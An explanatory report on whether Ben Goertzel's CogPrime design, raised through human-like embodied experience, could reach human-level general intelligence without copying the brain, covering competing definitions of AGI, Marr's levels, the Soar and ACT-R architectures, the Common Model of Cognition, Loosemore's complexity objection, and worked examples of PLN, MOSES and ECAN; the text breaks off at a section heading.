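# Can a machine with human-like embodied experience reach human-level general intelligence without copying the brain?

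## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could do roughly the full range of human mental work. AI researchers set out to build one in the mid-1950s, found the task very difficult, and mostly turned to programs for single jobs such as playing chess. By the 2000s a small group had returned to the original aim. One of its members, the American researcher Ben Goertzel, designed a system called CogPrime, which relies heavily on what psychologists know about human memory, attention and reasoning.

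Goertzel (2012), in *CogPrime*, predicts that a completed system of this design would reach human-level general intelligence after a modest amount of experience through a body in a reasonably rich and human-like world. It would do so "with significant difference from humans" and might be able to go further. The body could be a robot or a character in a virtual world. Goertzel offers the argument as a qualitative sketch, and in 2012 only part of the design existed as code. Goertzel, Ke and colleagues (2013) repeated the prediction in a peer-reviewed conference paper, *The cogprime architecture for embodied Artificial General Intelligence*. The reviewers could check the reasoning, but they had no completed system to examine.

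"Human-level" here describes what a system can do, regardless of how it works internally, so Goertzel can vary three things that are easy to confuse.

- Embodied experience is what a system learns from sensing and acting through a body, physical or simulated, among objects and people. Goertzel keeps this close to the human case. He wants senses and movements that roughly match ours, though he admits that nobody knows how close the match must be, and he recommends a path of development roughly like a child's.
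- A cognitive architecture is a fixed design of memories and processes, and of how they work together, meant to support a whole mind. Goertzel borrows much of his from psychology and departs from it where a computer can do the job better another way.
- Neural detail means the brain's actual cells, connections and chemistry. Goertzel leaves nearly all of it out.

An engineer could vary the childhood, the architecture and the neural detail independently. For example, someone could copy a brain perfectly but give it only text, or raise a plain learning program in a robot nursery without the architecture. If someone built CogPrime and raised it, and it failed, the failure alone would not show whether its childhood had been too thin, its architecture was wrong, or the neural detail it lacked was essential.

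### How much of the brain to copy

Whole brain emulation, the approach that copies the most from the brain, is software that reproduces a particular brain's neurons and connections closely enough to behave as that brain does. Its builders would need a very detailed scan, a good model of how each kind of neuron responds, and an enormous computer. Much of its appeal is that they would not need to understand how the brain thinks. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

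A brain-inspired design borrows much less from the brain than a copy does. Engineers take an algorithm or a feature of the brain's layout, such as the layered processing in the visual cortex, and build a new system around it that doesn't reproduce any particular person's brain.

Designers who start from cognitive psychology copy the way it divides the mind into functions and mostly ignore brain tissue. Psychologists distinguish memory for facts, skills and events, and they describe attention as a scarce resource that must be divided among goals. An architecture of this kind has a component for each of these functions. Examples include Soar and ACT-R, which Goertzel names as classical predecessors, and CogPrime, which he says is "not a model of human neural or cognitive structure or activity". CogPrime still takes some ideas from the brain. It manages attention partly by Hebbian learning,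 a rule inspired by neurons that strengthens the link between items that are active together.

A general learner with little built in copies the least from the brain. It combines a large network, a simple training rule and a lot of data. Language models are the familiar example. They are neural networks that engineers train mainly to predict text and then usually train further with rewards.

The phrase "neural network" misleads people because it sounds like a copy of a brain. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results, and passes the total through a simple function. Neurons inspired this design, but engineers choose the wiring to suit their training methods and chips. The weights normally start as random numbers, and training adjusts them step by step to reduce errors on the data. No unit corresponds to a cell in anyone's brain. An emulation would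 get its connections from a scan of a particular person's brain, so one could ask whether it behaved as that person does. No such comparison is possible for an artificial network of any size.

A system that is less like the brain may still seem more human. A language model copies almost none of the brain's anatomy, but it learns from a vast amount of human writing and may well talk more like a person than a CogPrime system would.

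### Three ways to define general intelligence

Goertzel notes that the AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter once collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence. His own working definition is the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments using limited resources. He thinks the main approaches describe largely the same thing, and they do overlap, but they differ about bodies and childhoods. A definition of general intelligence also needs to make its breadth explicit, so this report defines it as the ability to achieve many kinds of complex goals in many kinds of environment with limited resources.

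Legg and Hutter gave that idea a mathematical form in 2007. In their measure the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, each with its own way of handing out reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in an environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Every extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for most. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding K. A variant also charges the agent for the time and memory it uses.

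This sum gives no extra weight to everyday human settings such as kitchens and playgrounds, which puts a machine with a human-like upbringing at a disadvantage. Goertzel therefore adds that CogPrime would do better on such a measure if goals and environments like those of everyday human life carried more weight. The adjustment is reasonable, but it also means that he expects CogPrime to be general in roughly the way that people are, with a strong bias towards the world they live in.

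A second approach starts from tests of human ability. Psychologists have spent a century working out which test scores rise and fall together, and Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory sorts the results into broad abilities, each containing many narrower ones. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers argued about general intelligence largely without this literature. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) brought it into the debate with *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They score ten abilities, from general knowledge and mathematics to working memory and speed, and each counts for 10% of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scores 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scores 57%. In August 2026 the website Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still listed only those two systems,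 so these scores should not be taken to represent the best current systems.

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, which is the ability to take in new information from recent experience and keep it. For CogPrime, that zero matters more than either total. A system with this gap can know a great deal, but it cannot develop through experience as a child does, because it doesn't retain what happens to it.

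How much should a zero like that count? Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a plain average lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. He replaces it with a family of averages,

M_p = ((s₁^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

in which s₁ to s_n are the ability scores. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p falls the weakest scores drag the result down harder. (At p = 0 the formula gives way to the geometric mean.) Fourati then averages M_p over the range from p = −1 to p = 1. GPT-5 drops from 58, the total he works with, to 24, and GPT-4 drops from 27 to 7. The systems and their answers have not changed. He adds that the lower figures sit close to the same models' results on some hard reasoning benchmarks, but those are percentages of different things, and a few near matches prove little. The objection to averaging is sound without them. Hendrycks and colleagues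 half concede it: they say that a system with 90% overall and no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they advise publishing the whole profile beside the total.

People who do well on one broad ability tend to do well on the others, so a modest set of tests also indicates how they would do on abilities that weren't tested. A machine with a different design may not show this pattern, so the choice of abilities to test matters a good deal, and the lists differ. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, attention and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) are separate faculties, while Hendrycks and colleagues give neither a category of its own. Children explore without being prompted, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the psychometric definition also fails to specify whether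 answering well when prompted is enough.

The third approach is to set a practical task. Goertzel lists several that he and other researchers discussed after a workshop in 2009: passing as human in conversation, taking an online degree, controlling a robot that attends a university in person and graduates, and writing and publishing original science. He intends a finished CogPrime to do all of them. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes a household task, often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak: entering a stranger's house and making a pot of coffee.

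The answer depends partly on the definition of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. A system with no body could therefore score 100% and might take the online degree, yet be unable to make the coffee or attend the university in person. Anyone who asks whether general intelligence requires a body has to say first whether the definition includes using one. If it does, the answer is trivially yes. The interesting claim is that a body is needed, or at least helpful, for learning the things that the bodiless tests measure.

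The term was used just as loosely in September 2026, when Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but didn't define it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) responded that no generally accepted empirical test exists. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, agreed with Huang based on Forrester's own criteria, one of which is self-learning. It judged that Astra just barely met that criterion, while noting that what the system learns in a session disappears when the session ends. By that standard, a machine with no lasting memory of its own experiences can count as AGI. ARC Prize, which had tested Astra on unfamiliar puzzle games, declined to call it AGI. In ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh said there will probably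 never be a single test.

### What a different machine can share with a brain

The usual argument that a machine could match a brain without copying it draws on David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied sight. His book *Vision* (1982) distinguishes three levels at which one can describe any system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system works out and why that is the right thing to work out. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the system encodes information and the steps it follows. The level of implementation covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

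Marr himself used the simple example of a shop till. At the computational level, the till adds prices, and addition is right because the bill should not depend on the order in which the prices are entered. At the algorithmic level, it might represent prices as decimal or binary digits and carry from column to column. At the implementation level, gears, transistors, or a shopkeeper with a pencil might carry out these steps. Someone who knew everything about the gears still could not understand the till without knowing about addition.

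Multiple realisability is the general point that different physical systems can carry out the same function. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam used it to argue against the view that each mental state is a particular state of the human brain. An octopus has a very different nervous system from ours, but it would be odd to conclude from that alone that it cannot be in pain. Functionalism, the theory of mind that fits this observation, holds that what makes something a belief or a pain is its causal role: what causes it, how it affects other mental states, and what behaviour it leads to. Many philosophers doubt that functionalism is true of feelings, but the CogPrime claim does not require it to be. Human-level ability is a matter of what a system can do, and a machine could have it whether or not it feels anything.

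In Marr's terms, a brain emulation copies the implementation and thereby reproduces the algorithmic and computational levels without anyone having to understand them. With CogPrime, Goertzel aims for roughly the human computational level, with human-like goals in a human-like world, but writes new algorithms to achieve it. Developers of a language model specify little more than a training task, and the algorithm results from training.

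Multiple realisability supports a fairly modest conclusion. If the brain's abilities come from a function, and a computer can compute that function, then some program has those abilities without any neurons. Most researchers in the field accept that a computer could compute the function, but critics such as the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argue that human understanding involves something no computation can reproduce. Even if such a program exists, knowing that it does is a long way from having it.

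"Function" can be described in more or less detail. If hormones or the exact timing of nerve signals change how a person learns or decides, they belong to the algorithm rather than its implementation, and Marr's scheme does not mark where that line falls in a real brain. Goertzel strengthens this worry, perhaps more than he intends. He holds that evolution fitted the brain's parts very tightly to one another, and that AI has lacked cognitive synergy, his term for different learning and memory processes helping one another past points where each alone would stall. If the fit is that tight, a designer who copies the list of parts from a psychology textbook may lose what made them work together. Goertzel replies that engineers can design a fit of their own, but multiple realisability does not show that they can.

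An adult's abilities come from a starting design and years of learning, but the same experience can lead two learners to different conclusions. Suppose both see the numbers 2, 4, 8. One looks for doubling and expects 16 next, while the other looks for steps that grow by two and expects 14. Both rules fit the numbers seen so far. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit equally well. Arguments about what a machine is made of cannot show which inductive bias it would need to learn from a childhood as a human does.

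### Three questions in one

The claim about CogPrime therefore involves three questions, and evidence that helps answer one often doesn't help answer the others. The first is whether a machine that does not copy the brain could have human-level general intelligence in principle. Multiple realisability is relevant here, and anyone who answers no has to name something in living tissue that no program could supply.

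Another question is whether the experience would be enough. A suitable machine may be possible and still learn very little from a human-like childhood, because its design lacks what human infants are born with. The answer depends on what learners with different starting points actually learn from the same surroundings, so philosophy will not settle it.

Two questions remain: whether such a machine would be like us, and whether it would be safe. Goertzel expects its intellectual strengths and weaknesses to differ from ours. He also expects that, if its goals were ethical by common-sense standards and it reasoned rigorously about them, it could behave ethically more reliably than any human. A machine could pass every test of ability in this section and still use concepts we would not recognise or have goals we would not want it to have.

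## The case for designing a mind from cognitive psychology

Someone who wants to build a mind without copying the brain needs another source for the design. Cognitive psychology is the obvious candidate because it describes the mind in terms a programmer can use. For example, people can hold only a few things in mind at once, forget facts they rarely use, and get faster with practice. But these findings come from thousands of separate experiments, and a designer needs to know how one system could produce all of them.

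### Newell's programme

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, complained in 1973 that psychologists were playing twenty questions with nature. They ran experiments to settle one either-or question after another, such as whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once, and he doubted that the answers would ever add up to a theory of the mind. *Towards a Predictive Processing Implementation of the Common Model of Cognition* (2021) traces the search for theories of the whole mind to his argument that good experiments and piecemeal theories are not enough. In his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, Newell asked for a "single set of mechanisms for all of cognitive behavior" (quoted in *Anatomy of a Task*).

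A unified theory is harder to build than a theory of memory alone, because a psychologist who studies only memory can assume whatever kind of attention suits the theory. In a unified theory, the same memory that explains how people recall lists of words must also support mental arithmetic and chess, at the speeds people do them. Newell wanted researchers to write such theories as programs, because a program with a missing part doesn't run.

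He developed one himself in the early 1980s with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. They called it Soar and aimed it at general intelligence, as Brain Inspired's *BI 158 Paul Rosenbloom* recounts. Soar stores skills as if-then rules. Every rule whose conditions match the current contents of working memory fires. These rules propose and rate possible actions, and the system picks one and starts again. If the rules don't settle the choice, Soar treats the deadlock as a separate problem, works on it, and stores the solution as a new rule. For example, a Soar robot that once had to work out which of two corridors was shorter would take the shorter one the next time without working it out again.

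ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon University, stays closer to laboratory data. Each stored fact has an activation, which determines how quickly and reliably the system can recall it. Leaving aside the effects of context, the activation is

B = ln(Σ t_j^(−d))

where t_j is the time since the fact's j-th use and d is a rate of decay, usually 0.5. With that value, a single use counts half as much after four minutes as it did after one. The formula fits a good deal of human data on practice and forgetting, and it doesn't mention neurons.

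In 1991, John Anderson and Lael Schooler found a possible reason for the shape of the human forgetting curve. In newspaper headlines and in speech to young children, the chance that a word would recur depended on its past uses in much the same way that recall depends on past exposure. People seem to remember best the facts they are most likely to need. A machine in the same world would have good reason to forget at a similar rate, whatever its hardware.

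The best argument for borrowing from psychology is that some of its findings describe good solutions to problems the world poses, so they should carry over to a machine. Others may describe accidents of biology. Goertzel himself, in an essay calling for general laws of psychology, found it almost impossible to tell which features of human thought are necessary for intelligence and which are "kludges" produced by evolution.

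Newell also had a general reason for staying above the level of neurons. A neuron responds within milliseconds, the simplest deliberate act takes about a tenth of a second, and a small task may take ten seconds. Newell treated these timescales as separate layers, each with its own regularities. If he was right, a designer can work with the upper layers alone. But the doubt about Marr's levels applies here too, because some details of neurons may affect how people learn and decide.

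Rosenbloom, Laird and their colleague Christian Lebiere argue in The Conversation, on more practical grounds, that a model of human thought is a sensible place to start because humans are the only proven example of general intelligence. They accept that someone might build AGI in a fundamentally different way.

### What the architectures agree on

Between them, these three researchers had worked on Soar, ACT-R and a later architecture called Sigma. In 2017 they published what the three systems had in common as "A Standard Model of the Mind", taking the name from particle physics. Researchers now call it the Common Model of Cognition. According to *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (2024), it covers human minds and any others, natural or artificial, that are similar enough for researchers to model in the same way. It has five parts:

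- perception, which takes in information from the surroundings
- action, which controls the body
- working memory, a short-term store through which the other parts exchange information
- declarative memory, a long-term store of facts
- procedural memory, a long-term store of skills, which also selects what to do next.

Sixteen assumptions describe how these parts work, and *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) gives some examples. The parts run in parallel, but behaviour proceeds one decision at a time, and each decision takes humans about 50 milliseconds. There is no planning module, because a plan results from many such decisions. Learning is automatic. The three researchers explain in The Conversation that people don't choose what enters their long-term memory, which depends on what they happen to think about.

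Brain scans provide some support for the model. *A Neuro-mimetic Realization of the Common Model of Cognition* (2023) cites a study of 200 people doing a range of tasks, in which patterns of activity across brain areas were consistent with it. *Clarifying System 1 & 2 through the Common Model of Cognition* (2023) describes the neural evidence as strong. It may well be strong evidence about how the human brain is organised, but it doesn't show whether a machine with the same five parts would be intelligent.

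The agreement among the architectures is weaker evidence than it looks. The three researchers compared systems they had helped to build, and two of them had worked with Newell on Soar, so the architectures are not three independent discoveries. Bello and Bringsjord, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, question the standard of evidence for this convergence. Chella, Frixione and Lieto (2018) point out in *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind* that the systems also differ in how they represent concepts in declarative memory. *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) objects to the comparison with physics because a model of the mind has no obvious symmetry laws from which to make predictions, and researchers have not agreed how much detail to use in describing its elements.

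More importantly for CogPrime, the Common Model includes only what its supporters agree is necessary for human-like thought, so it leaves out emotion and metacognition, on which they haven't reached agreement. USC ICT's *2017 Symposium*, the organisers' page for a meeting on the model, says that leaving something out doesn't mean it is unimportant. The agreed parts alone are not enough to build a human-like mind.

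Rosie, a system based on Soar, learns 60 puzzles and games from instructions in English and can transfer what it learns from one game to another. It also learns to make a mobile robot fetch packages and patrol buildings. The Conversation presents Rosie as a step towards AGI. Rosie does learn from very little experience, but these tasks cover only a small part of the full range of human mental work.

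### The premises of the CogPrime argument

Goertzel predicts that a particular combination of the necessary parts will be enough. He distinguishes six kinds of memory and specifies how the system should handle each. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which describes a newer software framework for the design, explains how the design would provide each part of the standard model. It also offers the intuition that language models cannot make up for what they lack without radical changes to their architecture.

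In 2012 Goertzel listed 14 claims and suggested that a reader who accepts them should probably accept CogPrime as a viable approach. Some concern particular algorithms, ethics or self-improvement. Without those, the core of the argument comes down to six premises:

1. A system can achieve general intelligence by devoting much of its resources to its goals, using perception and memory to predict which actions will achieve them.
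2. With affordable computers and in a human-like world, it needs suitable methods for each of six kinds of memory (facts, skills, events, sensations, goals and attention), and these methods must work together.
3. Cognitive synergy occurs, and quickly enough to be useful.
4. The system should have roughly human senses and ways of acting.
5. It should develop along a path roughly like a child's.
6. Experience will then produce certain structures in its memory: a hierarchy of general and specific ideas, a web of associations, a model of itself and models of other people.

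Goertzel admits that he supports most of his claims only heuristically, with plausible reasons rather than proofs or test results. His argument also has a logical gap, because several of its premises are claims that something is important or is one good way to proceed. Those premises could all be true and the system could still lack something nobody thought to list. Only the premises about synergy and emerging structures could show that the parts are enough, and they have the least support.

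Goertzel largely assumes the premise about goals. Under his definition of intelligence, a system that works out how to achieve its goals counts as intelligent almost automatically. He later took seriously the view that the core of intelligence is changing oneself to understand the world in new ways and acquire new goals (Goertzel and Monroe, *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, 2017). If that view is right, a machine with fixed top-level goals could be very capable and still lack something that people have.

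Goertzel makes a better case for several kinds of memory. He grants that one method could handle everything in principle, but he expects it to be unacceptably inefficient. He points out that the brain has special structures for skills, such as the cerebellum, and that decades of practical computer science support the same conclusion. The argument from computer science has weakened since 2012. A language model stores its facts and many of its skills in a single set of weights and can still be very good at mathematics. On the other hand, GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, which is the sort of gap Goertzel would expect. If he is wrong about memory, CogPrime is more complicated than it needs to be, but it could still work.

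If Goertzel is wrong about synergy, CogPrime fails. It reasons and writes small programs by searching through possibilities, which multiply quickly: with ten options at each step, a ten-step chain of reasoning has ten billion possible paths. Each process therefore needs the others to narrow its search, and Goertzel says that without this help the processes will not work well enough. He had proved no theorems about synergy and had observed it only in simple cases. Goertzel and Monroe add that ten processes may help one another a great deal even if no five of them do, so a team could build half the system, see no benefit, and still not know whether the whole would work.

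The premise about senses and actions is more modest than it sounds. Goertzel calls a human-like body a "dramatic convenience" because programmers would find it extremely hard to hand-code all the biases that suit a mind to the human world. His conclusion still holds if a body is unnecessary, but the plan fails in practice if the body has to resemble ours much more closely than any available robot or virtual character does.

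Goertzel argues for giving CogPrime a childhood because the development of human children is the best understood route to adult intelligence. But children start with a human brain. Goertzel concedes that CogPrime lacks a young brain's developmental mechanisms, so it may not progress from a child's level to an adult's as automatically. This is a large concession, because those mechanisms may account for most of a child's progress to adult intelligence.

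He also gives reasons for expecting the right structures to emerge. The world contains hierarchies and other minds, and he has built in a slight bias towards representing them. He says the system otherwise mainly needs a flexible memory and processes that are "sufficiently intelligent" to notice such structures and mirror them. Requiring such processes comes close to assuming what he set out to show. If the structures don't appear, the system will have a large store of knowledge with little to organise it. Even if they do, nobody has shown that a mind with all of them would reach human-level intelligence.

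### What had to be known about flight

Defenders of this kind of design often point out that aeroplanes fly without copying birds. Goertzel makes a slightly different point, that powered flight seemed magical until engineers achieved it by carefully applying fairly ordinary principles. Both comparisons depend on what those engineers knew.

Many early inventors tried to copy flapping. Around 1800 the English engineer George Cayley separated two jobs that a bird's wings do together, which are holding the bird up and driving it forward. He gave the first job to a fixed wing. By the end of the century, experimenters could estimate lift with a simple formula,

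L = k · S · V² · C

where S is the area of the wing, V is its speed through the air, k is a constant for air pressure and C depends on the wing's shape and angle. Doubling the speed quadruples the lift. When Wilbur and Orville Wright tested a glider in 1901, it produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They built a small wind tunnel, tried out as many as 200 model wings, and measured the values themselves. They flew in December 1903, without using the mathematical theory of airflow that would later explain where lift comes from.

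The Wrights did not need a deep theory, which fits Goertzel and Monroe's remark that people have often built things that worked well long before anyone properly understood the principles. But the brothers did need Cayley's idea that lift can be separated from flapping, a rule for how lift changes with size and speed, and a cheap test on a small wing from which they could predict how a large one would behave.

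Intelligence research has only some of this. Legg and Hutter's measure defines a quantity to aim for, but nobody can calculate it exactly. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve as its size, data and computing power increase. This curve is a fair counterpart to the lift formula, but it predicts how well a model predicts text, not the abilities people care about.

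CogPrime has no such curve. Nobody can say which findings of psychology are essential to intelligence, as the wing is to flight, and which can be left out, as flapping was. CogPrime also has no equivalent of a wind tunnel, since, according to Goertzel, testing one component alone reveals little about it as a design for a thinking machine. The history of flight shows that engineers need not always copy nature, but it gives no reason to think that this design has kept the right parts of the mind.

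### Loosemore's objection and Goertzel's reply

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore thought the problem went deeper than a missing theory. *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006), a collection of his mailing list posts, starts from research on systems with many simple parts that interact and adapt. Most such systems behave chaotically, and some freeze. A few show orderly overall behaviour that nobody seems able to derive from the rules for the parts.

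Loosemore's example is Conway's Life, a game on a grid of squares that are either live or dead. A live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead square comes to life if exactly three are. These rules produce the glider, a pattern of five live squares that travels diagonally across the grid, although none of the rules describes movement. People discovered such patterns by running the game. He argues that no equation will ever take the rules and return all the regular patterns they produce.

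Loosemore thinks a mind that forms its own concepts while interacting with the world is very probably a system of this kind. Yet designers choose basic mechanisms that resemble the behaviour they hope to get. For example, to build a machine that reasons well about uncertainty, they assemble it from small pieces of probabilistic reasoning. Loosemore sees no good reason to expect the whole to behave as the pieces do. He suggests that such a machine may work well for a while on knowledge its programmers have carefully prepared, and then gradually stop working.

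Loosemore was criticizing designs based on probability theory, and CogPrime relies on a probabilistic logic. His objection also applies to borrowing from psychology, because psychologists mostly describe what a whole mind does. People can keep only a few items in mind, but that doesn't mean the brain contains a store with a few slots. The limit might result from many processes competing with one another, in which case an engineer who builds in the slots would copy the effect without its cause.

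Loosemore published the argument in 2007, in a volume that Goertzel co-edited. His remedy was for researchers to test many different local mechanisms systematically, observe how the resulting systems behave as a whole, and use the results to find a design.

He did not think AGI impossible, but Landgrebe and Smith do. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would run on a computer. Even if they are right about the brain, their conclusion also requires that a machine must model the brain to equal it, which CogPrime's designers reject. Complexity is still a more general concern, and *Over the Edge of Chaos?* (2026) proposes that too much of it could limit the performance of AI systems.

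Goertzel accepts much of Loosemore's description. He considers human-level intelligence complicated, because it has many sophisticated parts, and complex, because its overall behaviour is hard to predict from those parts. He agrees that existing mathematics cannot analyse such a system. But he argues that a team can still engineer one by starting from the best arguments it has, building and teaching a system, and adjusting the design as results come in.

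Conway's Game of Life partly supports him. No general method can predict what a starting pattern will eventually do, yet enthusiasts have built working computers inside the game by collecting patterns that behave reliably and arranging them to interact only in useful ways. But they found many of those patterns by experiment, as Loosemore would recommend.

Loosemore and Goertzel both want experiments, Loosemore to find a design and Goertzel to correct the one he already has. Goertzel's plan will work if his first version is close enough to a good one for him to learn from its failures what to change. His own account of synergy makes that doubtful, since a system with most of the right parts might show no sign of being nearly right.

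Language models are the best test of this dispute so far. Engineers developed them by training many networks, comparing them and keeping what worked. Nobody derived the models' abilities from the rule that adjusts their weights. Goertzel was right that people can engineer a system whose behaviour they cannot predict, and Loosemore was right about how much experimentation it would take. The engineers could run so many trials because small networks take little compute to train and a computer can score them automatically. A single trial of CogPrime requires building a nearly complete system and then taking it through a childlike period of learning.

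## How the CogPrime design is meant to learn, and what has been built

CogPrime keeps most of its knowledge in one large network, which Goertzel calls the AtomSpace. The nodes stand for objects, words, concepts, procedures and goals, and the links record how these relate, for example that cats eat mice. Every node and link has a truth value, which combines a probability with the amount of evidence behind it, and an attention value, which combines its short-term and long-term importance. Much of CogPrime's learning consists of changing these values and adding or deleting nodes and links.

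The network holds a concept in two forms. A few strong links capture the essentials of "tower", such as piling blocks on top of one another. Many more weak links connect the concept to every tower the system has built or seen. Goertzel expects that if the system lost the strong links, it could roughly rebuild them from the weak ones with some effort. Logical reasoning uses the strong links, and the weak links help direct attention.

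His premise that a mind needs suitable methods for six kinds of memory leads to these pairings:

| Kind of memory | What a robot in a preschool might keep there | Process that works on it |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative (facts) | Ben picks up red balls more often than blue ones | Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), a method of reasoning with uncertain facts |
| Procedural (skills) | How to fetch a ball | MOSES, which evolves small programs |
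| Episodic (events) | The morning the tower fell down | An internal simulation of the physical world |
| Sensory | What a red ball looks like from the side | A hierarchical perception network such as DeSTIN |
| Attentional | Which facts matter at the moment | ECAN, an internal economy |
| Intentional (goals) | Please the teacher | PLN and ECAN together |

### A rule with three blanks

The processes cooperate by filling in rules of the form

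context ∧ procedure → goal

which means that in a certain context, a certain procedure will probably achieve a certain goal. (The sign ∧ means "and".) Soar and ACT-R also run on if-then rules. In CogPrime each rule carries a probability, and the system can hold a rule with a part missing and look for something to put there.

Goertzel illustrates this with a virtual dog. Its owner says "fetch" when a ball is nearby, and the dog's goal is to please its owner. It has a context and a goal but no procedure, so MOSES searches for one. Another time, the dog wants food and remembers that begging has worked before. It lacks only a context, so PLN looks for a situation in which begging should work again, probably one with a friendly person.

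Once a rule is complete, PLN estimates how likely it is to hold. For example, if asking Bob for toys has worked, asking him for food may work too. Some rules need an idea the dog doesn't have yet. A dog that cannot predict which other dogs will be mean to it may notice what the mean ones have in common and form the concept of a pit bull without being taught it.

### How PLN draws a conclusion

PLN's basic step is a deduction with probabilities. Suppose the system must estimate how likely a tall, thin tower is to fall, but has never counted how often such towers do. It has data showing that 80% of tall, thin towers wobble and 90% of wobbly structures fall. Of all the structures it has seen, half wobble and 60% fall.

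Write A for tall, thin towers, B for wobbly structures and C for structures that fall. Then s_AB is the share of As that are also Bs, and s_B is the share of all structures that are Bs. The deduction rule is

s_AC = s_AB · s_BC + (1 − s_AB) · (s_C − s_B · s_BC) / (1 − s_B)

The part before the plus sign gives the share of tall towers that wobble and fall, which is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The rest of the formula gives the share that are steady but still fall. The system first calculates how often steady structures fall. It starts with the 60% of all structures that fall, subtracts the 45% that both wobble and fall (0.5 × 0.9), and divides the remaining 15% by the 50% of structures that are steady, to get 0.3. A fifth of tall towers are steady, so they add 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Adding the two parts gives a 78% chance that a tall, thin tower will fall.

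This follows from ordinary probability theory if, once the system knows whether a structure wobbles, the fact that it is a tall, thin tower makes no further difference to its chance of falling. Without that assumption, the four input numbers barely constrain the chance that a tall, thin tower falls. If such towers make up only 5% of all structures, the same numbers are consistent with all of them falling and with none falling.

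A system that chains many such steps together can therefore reach a wrong conclusion with high confidence. To guard against this, PLN tracks how much evidence lies behind each probability, since 80% of five towers is much weaker evidence than 80% of five hundred. Goertzel considers this essential for robots, because most of what they know comes from messy experience. He acknowledges that the brain seems to contain nothing that closely resembles formal logic. He chose logic because computers are fast and precise at it, and he extended it to handle uncertainty because everyday knowledge is uncertain.

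### How MOSES learns a skill

CogPrime represents skills as short programs in Combo, a variant of the programming language LISP. The MOSES algorithm, which the computer scientist Moshe Looks presented in his 2006 doctoral thesis, searches for programs that achieve a given goal. It starts with a population of candidates and scores each one on how well it achieves the goal, with a penalty for length. It then builds a statistical model of what the best candidates have in common and uses the model to generate the next batch.

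Two programs can look different and do the same thing, which makes it hard to learn from comparing them, so MOSES first rewrites every program in a standard form. For easier problems, CogPrime uses hill-climbing, which makes small changes to one program, keeps those that improve it, and starts again from a different program when no small change helps.

Goertzel reports that MOSES does much better than older evolutionary methods on some classes of problem, but says it needs more testing on hard problems. He doubts that Combo suits fine movements such as closing the fingers around a cup. A separate system would learn those movements, and Combo programs would call on them.

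His best example of cognitive synergy involves PLN and MOSES. A robot in a preschool is trying to predict whether Bob, a new playmate, will become a regular visitor. PLN tries the inferences that look promising but reaches no confident answer. It then gives MOSES lists of people who did and didn't become regular visitors, and MOSES searches for a program that distinguishes the two groups. It might find that older men in ties tend not to come back. Bob is wearing a tuxedo, so the rule doesn't quite apply, but PLN can reason that a tuxedo is similar formal dress and extend the rule to him.

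In this example, each process does something that the other does badly. But MOSES can find the rule about ties only if the robot has already recorded its visitors' ages and clothing as such, rather than as patches of colour. Much of the intelligence in the example lies in that earlier step.

### How the economy decides what to think about

When reasoning about the tower falling, PLN could use the tower's wobble, its colour, its builder or the day of the week as B in the formula. ECAN (economic attention networks) determines which of these PLN tries first.

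ECAN treats short-term importance as a currency. The goals that matter at the moment receive a budget, which is distributed to the processes and nodes that look useful for achieving them. Nodes pass some of their currency to others that have often been active at the same time. When something helps to achieve a goal, currency flows back to whatever contributed. If wobbling has helped to predict collapses before, it will have much more currency than the day of the week whenever the system thinks about towers. PLN then tries wobbling first and may never try the day of the week.

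The nodes with the most currency form a small attentional focus, which Goertzel compares to the seven or so items people can hold in mind. Long-term importance determines which nodes stay in fast memory after they leave the focus. If the same nodes repeatedly become important together, another process stores the group as a single new node, which PLN can then reason about.

A ten-step chain of reasoning with ten options at each step has ten billion possible paths. ECAN, CogPrime's attention system, has to discard most of the options without discarding the right ones. If it keeps two options at each step, about a thousand paths remain, which is few enough to search easily. But if it keeps the right option at each step 90% of the time, the whole correct chain survives only about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

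Goertzel says that ECAN is very simple on its own and learns from the other processes which things are worth thinking about together. PLN in turn needs ECAN to reason efficiently. Each could improve the other in an experienced system, but in a young one neither can help much yet, and his argument does not establish that both would improve rather than stall.

### Events, senses and goals

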